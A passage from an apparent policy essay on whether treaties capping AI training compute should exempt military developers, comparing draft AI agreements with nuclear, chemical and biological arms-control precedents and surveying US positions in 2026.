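A run of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times as large, so it would take two years. The paper calls its assumptions realistic but optimistic. The running example of a company with one base model and two customers used the same type of chip at a quarter of this effective speed, so the smaller run would take about a month and the larger one about eight years. But the 200,000 chips in that example would together pass 10^24 FLOP in under six hours.

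A small undeclared cluster could therefore reach the monitoring line but would be impractical for a prohibited run. The paper says the line may have to be lowered to eight chips but probably could not go much lower, because small clusters are hard to find and a stricter rule would start to affect hobbyists.

### Military sites stay in scope

Armed forces and intelligence agencies may have data centres unrelated to AI that exceed the 16-chip threshold. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these organisations may not want any monitoring, but their draft doesn't exempt them.

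Article VII requires continuous checks on how chips are used at every declared facility. Methods can include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and devices on the chips. Paragraph 5 lets the technical body choose different methods for different sites, based on how likely each site is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring, fewer visits by foreign inspectors and stricter security rules for those who enter.

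Some automated checks would reveal little about what an army is doing. Training a large model with 2025 methods requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. If an army's chips had only slow connections, it could use existing models to analyse intelligence but could not easily train a large new one. An inspector could verify that the connections were slow without seeing the intelligence.

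Checking military data centres less intrusively is very different from exempting them. If a treaty exempted them, an army could lawfully train a model there with 10^27 FLOP, and a rival that found out would have no grounds for complaint. Under the draft agreement, the same run is a violation, however lightly inspectors check the site. A rival could use evidence from its own intelligence services, and the accused country would have five days to explain itself. An engineer who reported the run would be entitled to protection and asylum. The technical body could also tighten its methods as monitoring technology improved, whereas removing an exemption would require an amendment to the treaty.

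The distinction disappears if the checks are too weak to find anything. Article VII guards against this by requiring the owner to switch off chips if the technical body can't get enough assurance that the chips aren't doing prohibited work. An army could therefore keep inspectors away from a cluster, but it might then be unable to use it.

The safeguard is weaker for the United States and China, however, because they are the first two members of the agreement's Executive Council and each can veto the technical body's decisions. The US government could block an order to switch off the Pentagon's chips. Inspections of suspected secret sites also require both members' consent, so either country could refuse one on its own territory. A country such as Brazil or France would have no such veto unless it joined the council.

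The authors worry that different rules for different sites could undermine the agreement if countries see them as unfair. They don't say who would object. A country with few military data centres might, because its rival would get the lighter checks for many more chips. Companies might also object to admitting inspectors when the military doesn't have to. Governments would also have a reason to call ordinary data centres sensitive, which would bring back the problem of deciding what counts as military. That problem would do less damage here than under a military exemption, because a government that succeeded would get lighter checks and not permission to train.

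Article IV of the draft requires American and Chinese inspectors at any training run above 10^22 FLOP, with no exception for military sites. Article VII(5) can reduce foreign inspectors' access when they are checking how chips are used, but it does not remove this requirement. An army that wanted to keep foreigners out of a data centre would have to do training runs above that threshold somewhere else.

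### How other drafts word it

Article IV does not mention the military, but it covers armed forces because it covers everything a country does. Article VII(5) would also make little sense if sensitive sites were exempt. A government might still argue that it would not have given up control over its armed forces without saying so.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which Akash Wasil helped write, explicitly covers military AI. It would have countries prohibit the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. It would also regulate systems above 10^21 FLOP.

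Miotti's text goes further than Scher and colleagues' draft in covering possession and use. The draft lets people keep running existing models, whereas Miotti's text would probably require the Pentagon to switch off most of the models on GenAI.mil. But Miotti's text covers enforcement in much less detail. It requires countries to report "large concentrations" of advanced hardware without defining the term, and it leaves inspections by independent evaluators to later negotiations. A defence ministry could accept that the treaty bound it and still dispute whether it had to declare a particular building.

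Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty would "ideally" apply to models from the private and public sectors, for civilian or military use. The word "ideally" suggests they could imagine negotiators settling for less. National AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, would set a threshold and examine every model above it during development. The treaty has no fixed ban, but if an institute found an unacceptable risk, the country would have to pause the work.

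For a military model, this would ease the secrecy problem but make trust more difficult. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so institutes would have to accept one another's results. For example, an American institute would test the Pentagon's model, and China would have to believe its report.

The thresholds vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing or verifying an international agreement. In the four that specify thresholds, bans begin between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and licensing or monitoring begins between 10^22 and 10^25. One of the bans at 10^27 is in *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and others, so Miotti has helped propose bans at both 10^24 and 10^27.

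The choice of threshold matters to an army at least as much as the wording on military use. A ban at 10^24 would stop it from training models that were already ordinary in 2025, while one at 10^27 would not have stopped any publicly known training run.

### Should an international laboratory be exempt?

Some supporters of a ban on large training runs would exempt one institution. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single, highly secure laboratory supported by its member countries, with everyone else barred from training a model above 10^24 FLOP.

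Hausenloy and colleagues argue that governments can't rely on testing finished models, because an advanced model might become dangerous during training. A laboratory without competitors could work slowly. It would begin with models about as capable as existing ones, try to make them provably safe, and stop if it failed. Member countries would share the benefits, so those with no chance of winning an AI race would have a reason to join. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a single centre might make slower progress on safety than many competing groups, and they would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories.

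This exemption is based on ownership, but it avoids the main difficulty with exempting state developers. The treaty names the only exempt owner, so a ministry can't qualify by buying 51% of a company.

The case against exempting an international laboratory is that if countries ban large training runs because nobody knows how to control the resulting models, the laboratory doesn't know either. A model that escaped its control would be just as dangerous as one that escaped from a company or an army. If the laboratory could train such models safely, governments would ask why their own laboratories couldn't use the same methods.

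Supporters can answer that haste is also dangerous, and that a monopoly removes the pressure to hurry. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether developers would lack the time or the knowledge to make a powerful model safe. More time helps in both cases, but if they lack the knowledge, the laboratory should do its research on smaller models first and wouldn't need the exemption yet.

*Taking control*, another proposal from 2023, would have the consortium enforce the global limit as well, so the only organisation allowed to exceed the limit would also police it. A treaty would also need to settle whether members' armed forces could use the laboratory's models. If they could, the exemption might become a shared military programme, and countries outside it would have good reason to build their own.

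Scholefield and colleagues propose no exemption for an international institute. An exemption matters less under their treaty than it would under a ban, because the institute could train large models if it passed the same audits as everyone else. They also describe a compromise by Tolga Bilge that would let a joint laboratory exceed a general limit of 10^23 FLOP, up to a maximum of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

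Scher and colleagues reject a joint project for now because they think nobody could run it safely. They would consider a globally monitored one as part of the conditions for ending the halt. Waiting until then seems sensible because negotiators would have better evidence about whether the joint laboratory could control what it built. They also wouldn't have to justify to every country's military why the joint laboratory was exempt and its own was not.

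### The company with two customers

Training the base model in the running example takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Under that limit, the company could not train it, whether for the public, the ministry or both. Turning it into a state project would not help, because the limit would apply to the state too.

If the company had trained the model before the agreement took effect, both customers could keep using it.

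With a ban at 10^27 FLOP and licensing above 10^25, the company could train the model with a licence. It would need that licence whether or not the ministry was a customer, so it would have no reason to describe civilian work as military. Regulators would examine the run once, and both versions would come from a base model they had already checked.

### Harmless military models

A threshold also covers harmless military models. Training TildeOpen, a Latvian company's language model, took about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. A defence ministry would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors to train a translation model with that much compute. Training Apertus, a public Swiss model, took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a ministry would be barred from using that much without an exception, even if it only wanted a model to help with supply manuals.

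The authors accept this drawback because they think setting the threshold too high would be much worse. Someone less worried about superintelligence could reasonably disagree. But the objection is mainly to the threshold's level, since a ban at 10^27 would affect neither model. It is a poor argument for a military exemption, because a civilian translation model is just as harmless and would still be subject to the limit.

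Exceptions can help with the remaining cases. They make the rules depend on a model's purpose again, which caused so much trouble for a general defence exemption. But here the developer has to persuade an outside body before training begins, and that body can examine the code and data, so a ministry can't simply declare that its model is for defence. The arrangement could still fail if the US and China agreed not to veto exceptions for each other's armies.

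### Military secrets

Defence ministries have a stronger objection to showing their training data to foreigners. According to the commentary, some of this data is likely to be classified. To limit the risk, the draft would require staff of the technical body to examine data under supervision, have the system log their access, and forbid inspectors to take storage devices away.

Countries other than the United States and China would have particular reason to worry, because Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to those two governments unfiltered. A French general might doubt that the protections in Article IV would still work under that requirement.

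An army can avoid much of the problem by keeping its secret training small. It doesn't have to report training that uses less than 10^22 FLOP, which is enough to fine-tune an existing trillion-parameter model on about 1.7 billion tokens of classified reports. It would have to show its data only for training runs large enough to produce a new, broadly capable model.

This doesn't protect the locations and numbers of the chips, which countries would have to register, with updates every 90 days. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that governments may refuse to include military data centres in such a register. Barnett, who also worked on the draft agreement, thinks that satellite images, studies of power infrastructure and purchase records could partly replace inspections at sensitive sites.

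Keeping inspectors out also harms honest governments. As Barnett points out, a country with no secret AI programme still has to convince its rivals of that. An exemption for military sites would make this almost impossible, because the rivals would have no agreed way to check. They might then start programmes of their own as a precaution.

### A threshold that ages

As training methods improve, developers can train more capable models without crossing a fixed threshold. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose training a model takes exactly the limit of 10^24 FLOP when the agreement takes effect. The table shows what happens to an equally capable model if progress continues at that rate.

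| Years later | FLOP needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |

After a little more than four years, training the model takes less than 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for monitoring. A developer could then train it in about a week on chips that nobody has to declare.

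Progress could be much faster. Barnett cites estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and at the highest rate the same change would take less than 14 months. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

Most drafts deal with this by letting someone change the threshold. Miotti would have countries meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Scholefield and colleagues leave revisions to the AI safety institutes and mention a suggestion that regulators revise it every few months. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the director of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The technical body would also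 test models from approved training runs to learn how much developers can now achieve with a given amount of computation.

Lowering the threshold eventually stops working, because inspectors have to find ever smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still detect most data centres with the power of about 10,000 H100s, but that detection gets much harder below that size. They expect such detection to become unworkable before tracking new chips or monitoring known sites does. Each reduction would also bring more military computers under the agreement, which would strengthen the objection about secrets.

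Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better training methods as well. The restriction would apply to military laboratories and would be harder to verify than a limit on chips, since a few researchers with ordinary computers can make progress. It is probably the most controversial part of their plan, and they say they dislike it themselves. Without it, though, the original thresholds would last only a few years by their own figures.

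Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU raise its threshold over time so that the rule keeps picking out the most capable models of the day, which use more computation every year. A treaty meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger instead has to lower its threshold as methods improve. Governments that agreed on a number but not on its purpose would soon disagree about how to revise it.

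Exempting state developers becomes more dangerous as a fixed threshold ages. An army could combine improved methods with unlimited computation, while civilian developers would have the same methods but limited computation. The ageing itself is not a reason to exempt the military, since better methods help armies and companies alike.

### What armies do with the models they have

A limit on training does not stop an army from using an existing model to choose targets. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Pentagon could keep running today's models in Maven, and China's armed forces could keep running DeepSeek and Qwen. Both could also get better results without more training by giving the models better tools or more time to work on each problem.

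Someone whose main concern is autonomous weapons or mass surveillance will therefore find this design disappointing. The authors chose it deliberately because they don't think existing models are dangerous enough to justify monitoring everything people do with them, and they want to preserve the benefits. Barnett adds a practical reason to concentrate on training. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so inspectors have a much better chance of finding a training run than a model in use.

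A limit on training can be combined with rules on use. Scher and colleagues outline possible steps towards their proposed agreement, starting with a joint declaration by the United States and China against certain uses of AI. It would include a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, hospitals and financial systems. The promise would have to bind the armed forces to be worth making, and the two governments could make it without allowing inspectors into their data centres.

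## How nuclear, chemical and biological treaties handled the same problem

Nuclear explosives, uranium, toxic chemicals and dangerous germs all have civilian as well as military uses. For each, treaty negotiators had to decide whether a rule should depend on purpose, quantity or who was doing the work.

### Nuclear explosions

In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours and to free natural gas trapped in rock. The United States eventually carried out 27 such explosions and the Soviet Union more than 120, including a few to seal burning gas wells. Bomb designers could also have learned something from any of these explosions.

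The first test ban treated civilian and military nuclear explosions alike. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and extended the ban to "any other nuclear explosion" in those places. George Ball, then acting secretary of state, told President Kennedy that the ban covered both kinds of explosion because they were hard to tell apart "without additional controls", according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Underground explosions remained legal, and the nuclear powers kept testing intensively, as a participant in the later talks recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007).

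On 3 July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Each promised not to carry out any underground "nuclear weapon test" above 150 kilotons, according to PNND, a network of parliamentarians who favour disarmament. The limit was about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Article III exempted peaceful nuclear explosions and called for a separate treaty on them.

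On its own, this limit would have been easy to avoid, because a government could have set off a 500-kiloton device and called it an excavation. A White House text from May 1976, in the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, says there is "no essential distinction" between the technology of a peaceful device and that of a weapon. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), President Ford's administration did not send the first treaty to the Senate until negotiators had finished the second.

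The second treaty took six rounds of talks over 18 months. It set the same limit as the first, 150 kilotons for any single explosion. According to FAS, it covers every nuclear explosion outside the weapon test sites listed under the first treaty. An observer therefore did not need to know why an explosion had happened, because its location determined which treaty applied and the limit was the same under both.

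Negotiators still had to define a peaceful application, and they added an agreed statement, which Aerospace Corporation mentions, on activities that do not count as one. Testing a new explosive device did not count, even if the device was meant for digging canals, and such tests had to take place at the weapon test sites.

The treaty makes one concession to civilian engineers. Because digging a canal takes a row of charges, it allows a group of explosions to total up to 1,500 kilotons, provided that none exceeds 150. If the group's total exceeds 150 kilotons, the other country can send observers to measure each explosion, so a government that wants the higher limit has to accept more inspection. Military exemptions in AI rules, by contrast, usually combine looser limits with less inspection.

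Neither country ratified the treaties for years, but in 1976 both announced that they would observe the 150-kiloton limit. In the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly reported that Soviet tests had probably exceeded it. Many seismologists disagreed, because the rock under the main Soviet site carries shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so an explosion of the same size there looks larger from far away. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The treaties came into force on 11 December 1990 with much stronger checks.

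The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 dropped the yield threshold and the distinction between weapons tests and peaceful explosions. It reused the 1963 wording, which banned any nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion", but applied it everywhere. China had wanted to keep peaceful explosions legal, but settled for a clause that lets a future conference reconsider them, only by consensus and only if the explosions bring no military benefit.

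NTI's *PNE Treaty* points out that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not come into force because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. The test-ban treaty's monitoring stations already work, though, and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

The 1974 treaty alone resembled an exemption by purpose, though it exempted civilian rather than military work. The 1974 and 1976 treaties together came close to threshold coverage, because calling an explosion peaceful no longer raised the limit on its yield. The 1996 treaty set the threshold at zero. Negotiators moved away from purpose with each treaty after 1974, which is fairly good evidence that exempting by purpose was unworkable for a device that looks the same whether its use is civilian or military.

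The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear weapon tests at 150 kilotons, is limited evidence that a limit on AI training would work equally well. Instruments thousands of kilometres away can record an underground explosion, but nobody can measure a training run at that distance, so the plan by Scher and colleagues depends on declared sites and inspectors. A fixed amount of computation also produces a more capable model every year, while a 150-kiloton explosion does as much damage today as it did in 1974.

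A limit on training would restrict what an army can have much more directly than a limit on nuclear tests does, because a training run produces the model itself. A nuclear test checks a design, and designers can learn a lot from a smaller explosion. The American B83 bomb, with a maximum yield of about 1,200 kilotons, entered service in 1983, seven years after the United States began to observe the 150-kiloton limit on tests.

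### India's "peaceful" explosion

India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert six weeks before the superpowers signed the 1974 treaty. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. India had promised both countries that it would use the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes.

The Indian government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and argued that it had kept its promise. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, said publicly that the device had been a bomb. India tested nuclear weapons openly the following year.

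The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had closed this gap for its members. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them "or other nuclear explosive devices", so the ban applies whatever the device's purpose. But India had not joined, and it had promised Canada and the United States only to keep to peaceful purposes. Canada ended nuclear cooperation with India in 1976, and the main exporting countries formed a group to tighten their terms.

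A supplier's ban on military use of an AI model has the same weakness as these promises and is even harder to enforce. Canada could at least withhold further fuel and parts, whereas the Chinese military researchers who adapted Llama against the terms of Meta's licence already had everything they needed.

India's explosion, estimated at around 10 kilotons, was also far too small for the superpowers' limit to have affected it. A limit set for the most advanced programmes may do nothing about a newcomer, and an AI treaty with a threshold of 10^27 FLOP would have the same drawback.

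### Uranium for submarines

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all their peaceful nuclear activities. This requirement does not cover one legal military use, fuel for submarine reactors. InDepthNews reports that the model safeguards agreement of the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153, addressed this gap mainly because of Italy and Germany.

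Paragraph 14 of that agreement, which FAS reproduces, lets a country use nuclear material in a "non-proscribed military activity" without the normal safeguards. The country must first tell the IAEA about the activity and make clear that it has not promised to use this material only for peaceful purposes, and that it will not make explosives from it while safeguards are suspended. The country and the agency then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, when safeguards will stop. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The country must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material.

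The agency agrees only to matters such as timing and reporting. Its agreement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". Inspectors can therefore ask how much uranium the navy has taken, but not whether it needs the submarine.

No country has yet completed such an arrangement. Canada considered buying nuclear-powered submarines in the 1980s but gave up the plan. Three countries without nuclear weapons now have programmes that need special terms for their fuel.

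| | Australia | Brazil | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | Article 14, which follows paragraph 14 | Article 13 of a joint agreement with Argentina | Article 14, which follows paragraph 14 |
| Normal safeguards on the fuel | Suspended during military use | Continue under "special procedures" | Suspended during military use |
| Fuel | Highly enriched uranium from the United States and Britain | Low-enriched uranium made by Brazil's navy | Supplier not settled |
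| Stage of talks | Consultations continuing in June 2026 | Technical talks, faster by late 2025 | Formal notice given by September 2026 |
| First submarine | Early 2030s | 2038 | Launch in the mid-2030s |

Australia will get its submarines through AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States. The Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna (2026), in *Agenda item 11*, reported that Australia and the IAEA were still negotiating the arrangement and had held further talks in Australia in March. The IAEA has also visited sites and taken environmental samples there. Once the two agree on an arrangement, the IAEA's director general will send it to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors for "appropriate action", a phrase that leaves open whether the board can reject it.

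Australia has a strong reason to finish the talks. An August 2024 agreement bars Britain and the United States from transferring any fuel until the arrangement is in place, according to *Navigating Responsible Stewardship of Nuclear-Powered Submarines*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment collection edited by Kwong and Dalton.

Brazil's Article 13 covers nuclear propulsion for any vehicle, including submarines (IAEA, 2024). Unlike paragraph 14, it keeps safeguards in place in an adapted form. Uranium enrichment, fuel production and reactor construction also stay under safeguards, with protection for secrets. Japan's representative noted in November 2025 that Brazil and the IAEA had sped up their technical discussions (Shimizu (2025), *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). Brazil and the IAEA still have plenty of time to agree on the procedures. *Brazil Nuclear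 Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that the first submarine is 13 years late and that the navy says it needs another $194 million a year.

South Korea, the newest case, has formally requested talks under Article 14, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). At the IAEA board's meeting on 18 November, China's ambassador objected that the board and all member states, not only the IAEA and Seoul, should decide how to monitor the fuel. The US State Department replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate, according to Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026).

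China has made the same argument about AUKUS for years, and held a workshop on it in April 2025 (Permanent Mission of China, *Chair's Summary*, 2025). The AUKUS countries answer that the treaty's drafters foresaw nuclear submarines (UK government, *UK right of reply on behalf of AUKUS partners*, 2025). Both sides have obvious strategic interests. The dispute has lasted partly because the text allows an exemption without specifying who makes the final decision on its terms.

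Tariq Rauf, a nuclear policy specialist, considers paragraph 14 a loophole. In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* (Rauf, 2026), he warns that the three programmes will put several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium outside the accounting system. The Australian fuel will be weapons-grade. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of such uranium as enough for one bomb, so a thousand kilograms would be enough for 40. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium, reprocess fuel or open the reactors, but Rauf asks whether a later government could reverse those promises. He also notes that in 2004 the IAEA reported secret South Korean experiments with enrichment and plutonium.

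James Casterton, who used to chair the agency's advisory group on safeguards, thinks the difficulties are manageable. Australia will receive its fuel in welded units that nobody can open while the submarine is in service. In his chapter of Kwong and Dalton's collection, he suggests that inspectors could visit the submarines in port or dry dock to confirm that the fuel is still there. Brazil's reactors need refuelling, so he thinks these visits matter more there. He admits that the amount of fuel will be secret, and that the navies will probably not allow the agency's usual seals and cameras on board. His solution is to check the country as a whole before, during and after military use.

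Paragraph 14 most resembles the AI design that exempts military end uses, out of the three. The paragraph removes safeguards from a use of the uranium, but enrichment in a member country without nuclear weapons stays under safeguards. Brazil's version is closer to the lighter checks that Scher and colleagues propose for sensitive military data centres, because the rules still apply and only the method of checking changes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also has something like an exemption for state developers, since it doesn't require its five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards.

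The comparison with submarine fuel fails mainly because uranium is counted and used up. A kilogram in a reactor can't also be in a bomb factory, and if some goes missing, the accounts will eventually show a gap, which the International Atomic Energy Agency calls "material unaccounted for". Safeguards can end for good once the uranium has been consumed or diluted beyond use. By contrast, running a model doesn't use it up, and a defence ministry can copy it, leave the original where inspectors expect it, and use the copy for something else.

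AI chips are more like uranium because inspectors can count them. But returning chips would prove less than returning uranium. If an army withdrew 10,000 chips from monitoring for a year and then returned every one, inspectors could not tell from the chips whether the army had used them to train a forbidden model or to analyse photographs.

The exempt use is also different from the one the treaty is meant to prevent, since a submarine reactor powers a ship and the treaty is aimed at bombs. With AI, an exempt military use, such as breaking into power grids, may be what a treaty is meant to prevent.

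### Chemicals and the one-tonne limit

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, combines a ban by purpose with limits on quantity. Article II defines chemical weapons to include any toxic chemical "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The exception applies only as long as the types and quantities of the chemical are consistent with such a purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical attack, and military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity, such as fuelling rockets with a poisonous propellant.

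If the Chemical Weapons Convention relied only on its purpose test, inspectors would have to guess at intentions. Negotiators therefore also limited the quantities of the most dangerous chemicals. Schedule 1 of the convention lists agents such as sarin, VX and mustard gas, which have few civilian uses. A country may have them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. It may hold no more than one tonne of them in total and acquire no more than one tonne in a year.

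Nearly all production has to take place at a single small-scale facility, which the government approves and declares. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and the combined volume of those larger than five litres may not exceed 500 litres. It also may not be set up for continuous production. These rules make it difficult to convert the facility quickly to large-scale production.

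| Where a country makes Schedule 1 chemicals | Permitted purposes | Yearly limit |
|---|---|---|
| The single small-scale facility | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | Within the national one-tonne limit |
| One other approved facility | Protective | 10 kg |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg each |
| Small laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g each |

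Inspectors visit all of these except the small laboratories, which don't have to declare anything. Protective work of the kind armies do can't use that exception, so it gets more inspection than civilian research on the same scale. A university chemist may make 50 grams of a listed agent for medical research without declaring it, but a defence scientist who wants the same amount to test a detector must work at a declared site. International inspectors visit Britain's single small-scale facility, which is at Porton Down, a defence laboratory.

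By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, under international supervision. But the convention hasn't stopped every violation. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the convention, concluded that Syria's air force had attacked with chlorine and sarin after Syria joined in 2013. In 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain held Russia responsible, which Russia denied.

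Novichok agents were not on Schedule 1 at the time, and member countries added them only in 2020. They were still illegal as weapons, because the purpose test covers any toxic chemical. The list was useful too, because it gave inspectors something to measure. An AI treaty could use the same combination, with a compute threshold for inspectors to check and a general ban on, say, developing AI for attacks on hospitals.

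The Chemical Weapons Convention most resembles threshold coverage, since its limits apply to every owner, including armies. It also allows a little defensive work, which a complete ban would not. An AI treaty could copy this by allowing each country one declared military training centre. A centre with 1,000 of the chips in the running example, working at the same speed, could perform about 8 × 10^24 FLOP a year, or roughly a sixtieth of the compute used in the base model's training run. Inspectors would count the chips, much as they now measure reaction vessels at chemical sites.

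But a tonne is a useful limit because quantity matters in chemical war. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States about 28,000. A tonne of sarin could still kill a great many people, but it would not supply an army for a long campaign. An army with one copy of a model could make as many more as it had chips to run. The one-tonne limit also counts sarin kept from earlier years. A limit on training would likewise have to count the total across years, or a military laboratory could keep adding training to the same model every year.

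An even larger difference is commercial. Hardly anyone outside defence and research needs sarin, so the limit costs industry almost nothing. Companies want the largest training runs for their civilian products, and a low limit on training runs would cost them billions. In this respect a general-purpose model is more like chlorine, which industry makes in huge quantities to treat water and produce plastics. The convention has no quantity limit on chlorine and depends entirely on the purpose test, which did not stop Syria's air force from repeatedly dropping it.

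### Biology and the civilian front

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 relies on purpose alone. Members promise never to develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The Chemical Weapons Convention later used a similar purpose test, but the biological treaty has no numerical limits, list of agents, declared facilities or inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

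The Soviet government helped write the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially belonged to the civilian microbiology industry. Some made vaccines and other medical products, but the defence ministry paid for the secret work and set its requirements. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director until he left in 1992, later said that about 30,000 people had worked there.

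Biopreparat's civilian disguise worked because almost everything a weapons laboratory needs also has a peaceful use. Scientists grow anthrax to make vaccines, and fermenters that produce pesticides can also produce weapons. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, Biopreparat ran a plant that publicly made agricultural and other civilian products, and satellite photographs of the buildings could not show what they were for. Alibek, who once directed the plant, said that in wartime it could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year.

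In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but even this did not expose the programme. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the laboratory but had no right to inspect it.

The West learned the scale of Biopreparat in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its Leningrad institutes, defected to Britain. British and American experts visited several sites in January 1991, but their hosts still denied running a weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Countries then spent years negotiating an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger commercial and defence secrets.

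Of the AI designs, exempting military end uses is the closest to the Biological Weapons Convention, except that the convention exempts peaceful purposes. Under the convention, the same culture of bacteria is legal or illegal depending on what someone intends to do with it. The convention also applies this test at the development stage, as an exemption for "defence" training would. The Soviet Biopreparat programme shows how much a government can hide under such a test when nobody checks.

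The chemical convention uses nearly the same purpose test as the biological convention and has had better results, so the biological convention's failure does not show that such a test always fails. The main difference is that chemical inspectors can measure quantities and have the right to enter sites. Biology may also be harder to inspect, because a small sample can grow into a large stock. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the failure came from the treaty's wording and how much from the absence of inspectors.

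Biopreparat is a stronger argument against exempting state developers. The Soviet government had to build this civilian front for its biological weapons programme because the Biological Weapons Convention covered military laboratories too. Under an AI treaty that exempted state developers, a government could train its models openly in a defence ministry building, and other countries would have no legal grounds to object.

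AI models are more like germs than nerve agents, because anyone who has one copy can make more. Counting what a laboratory holds is therefore nearly useless for both models and germs. But a biological weapons programme can start with bacteria from nature and a fermenter in a vaccine factory, whereas developing a new frontier model requires a very large data centre, which is much harder to disguise than the Soviet bioweapons plant at Stepnogorsk.

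## Would the major military powers accept limits on their own training?

The nuclear and chemical treaties bind armies because governments agreed to them. A limit on AI training would need the agreement of at least the United States and China, and neither has publicly offered to limit the computation its own armed forces use to train a model. Their statements in 2026 mostly concern how soldiers use AI, what companies release, or the general principle that people should stay in control.

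### The United States

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" fighting force that receives new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. In it, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't reliably do what people intend. The strategy covers buying and using models and sets no ceiling on training, but a ceiling that slowed commercial releases would work against its main aim.

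President Trump's executive order of June 2026, which concerns the release of models, called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls the same month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. The administration is evidently willing to restrict a company's finished models, but that is little evidence that it would restrict its own.

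Trump's tone changed during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Ten days later he met Xi Jinping at the White House, where Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two still agreed to set up an AI safety channel, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China.

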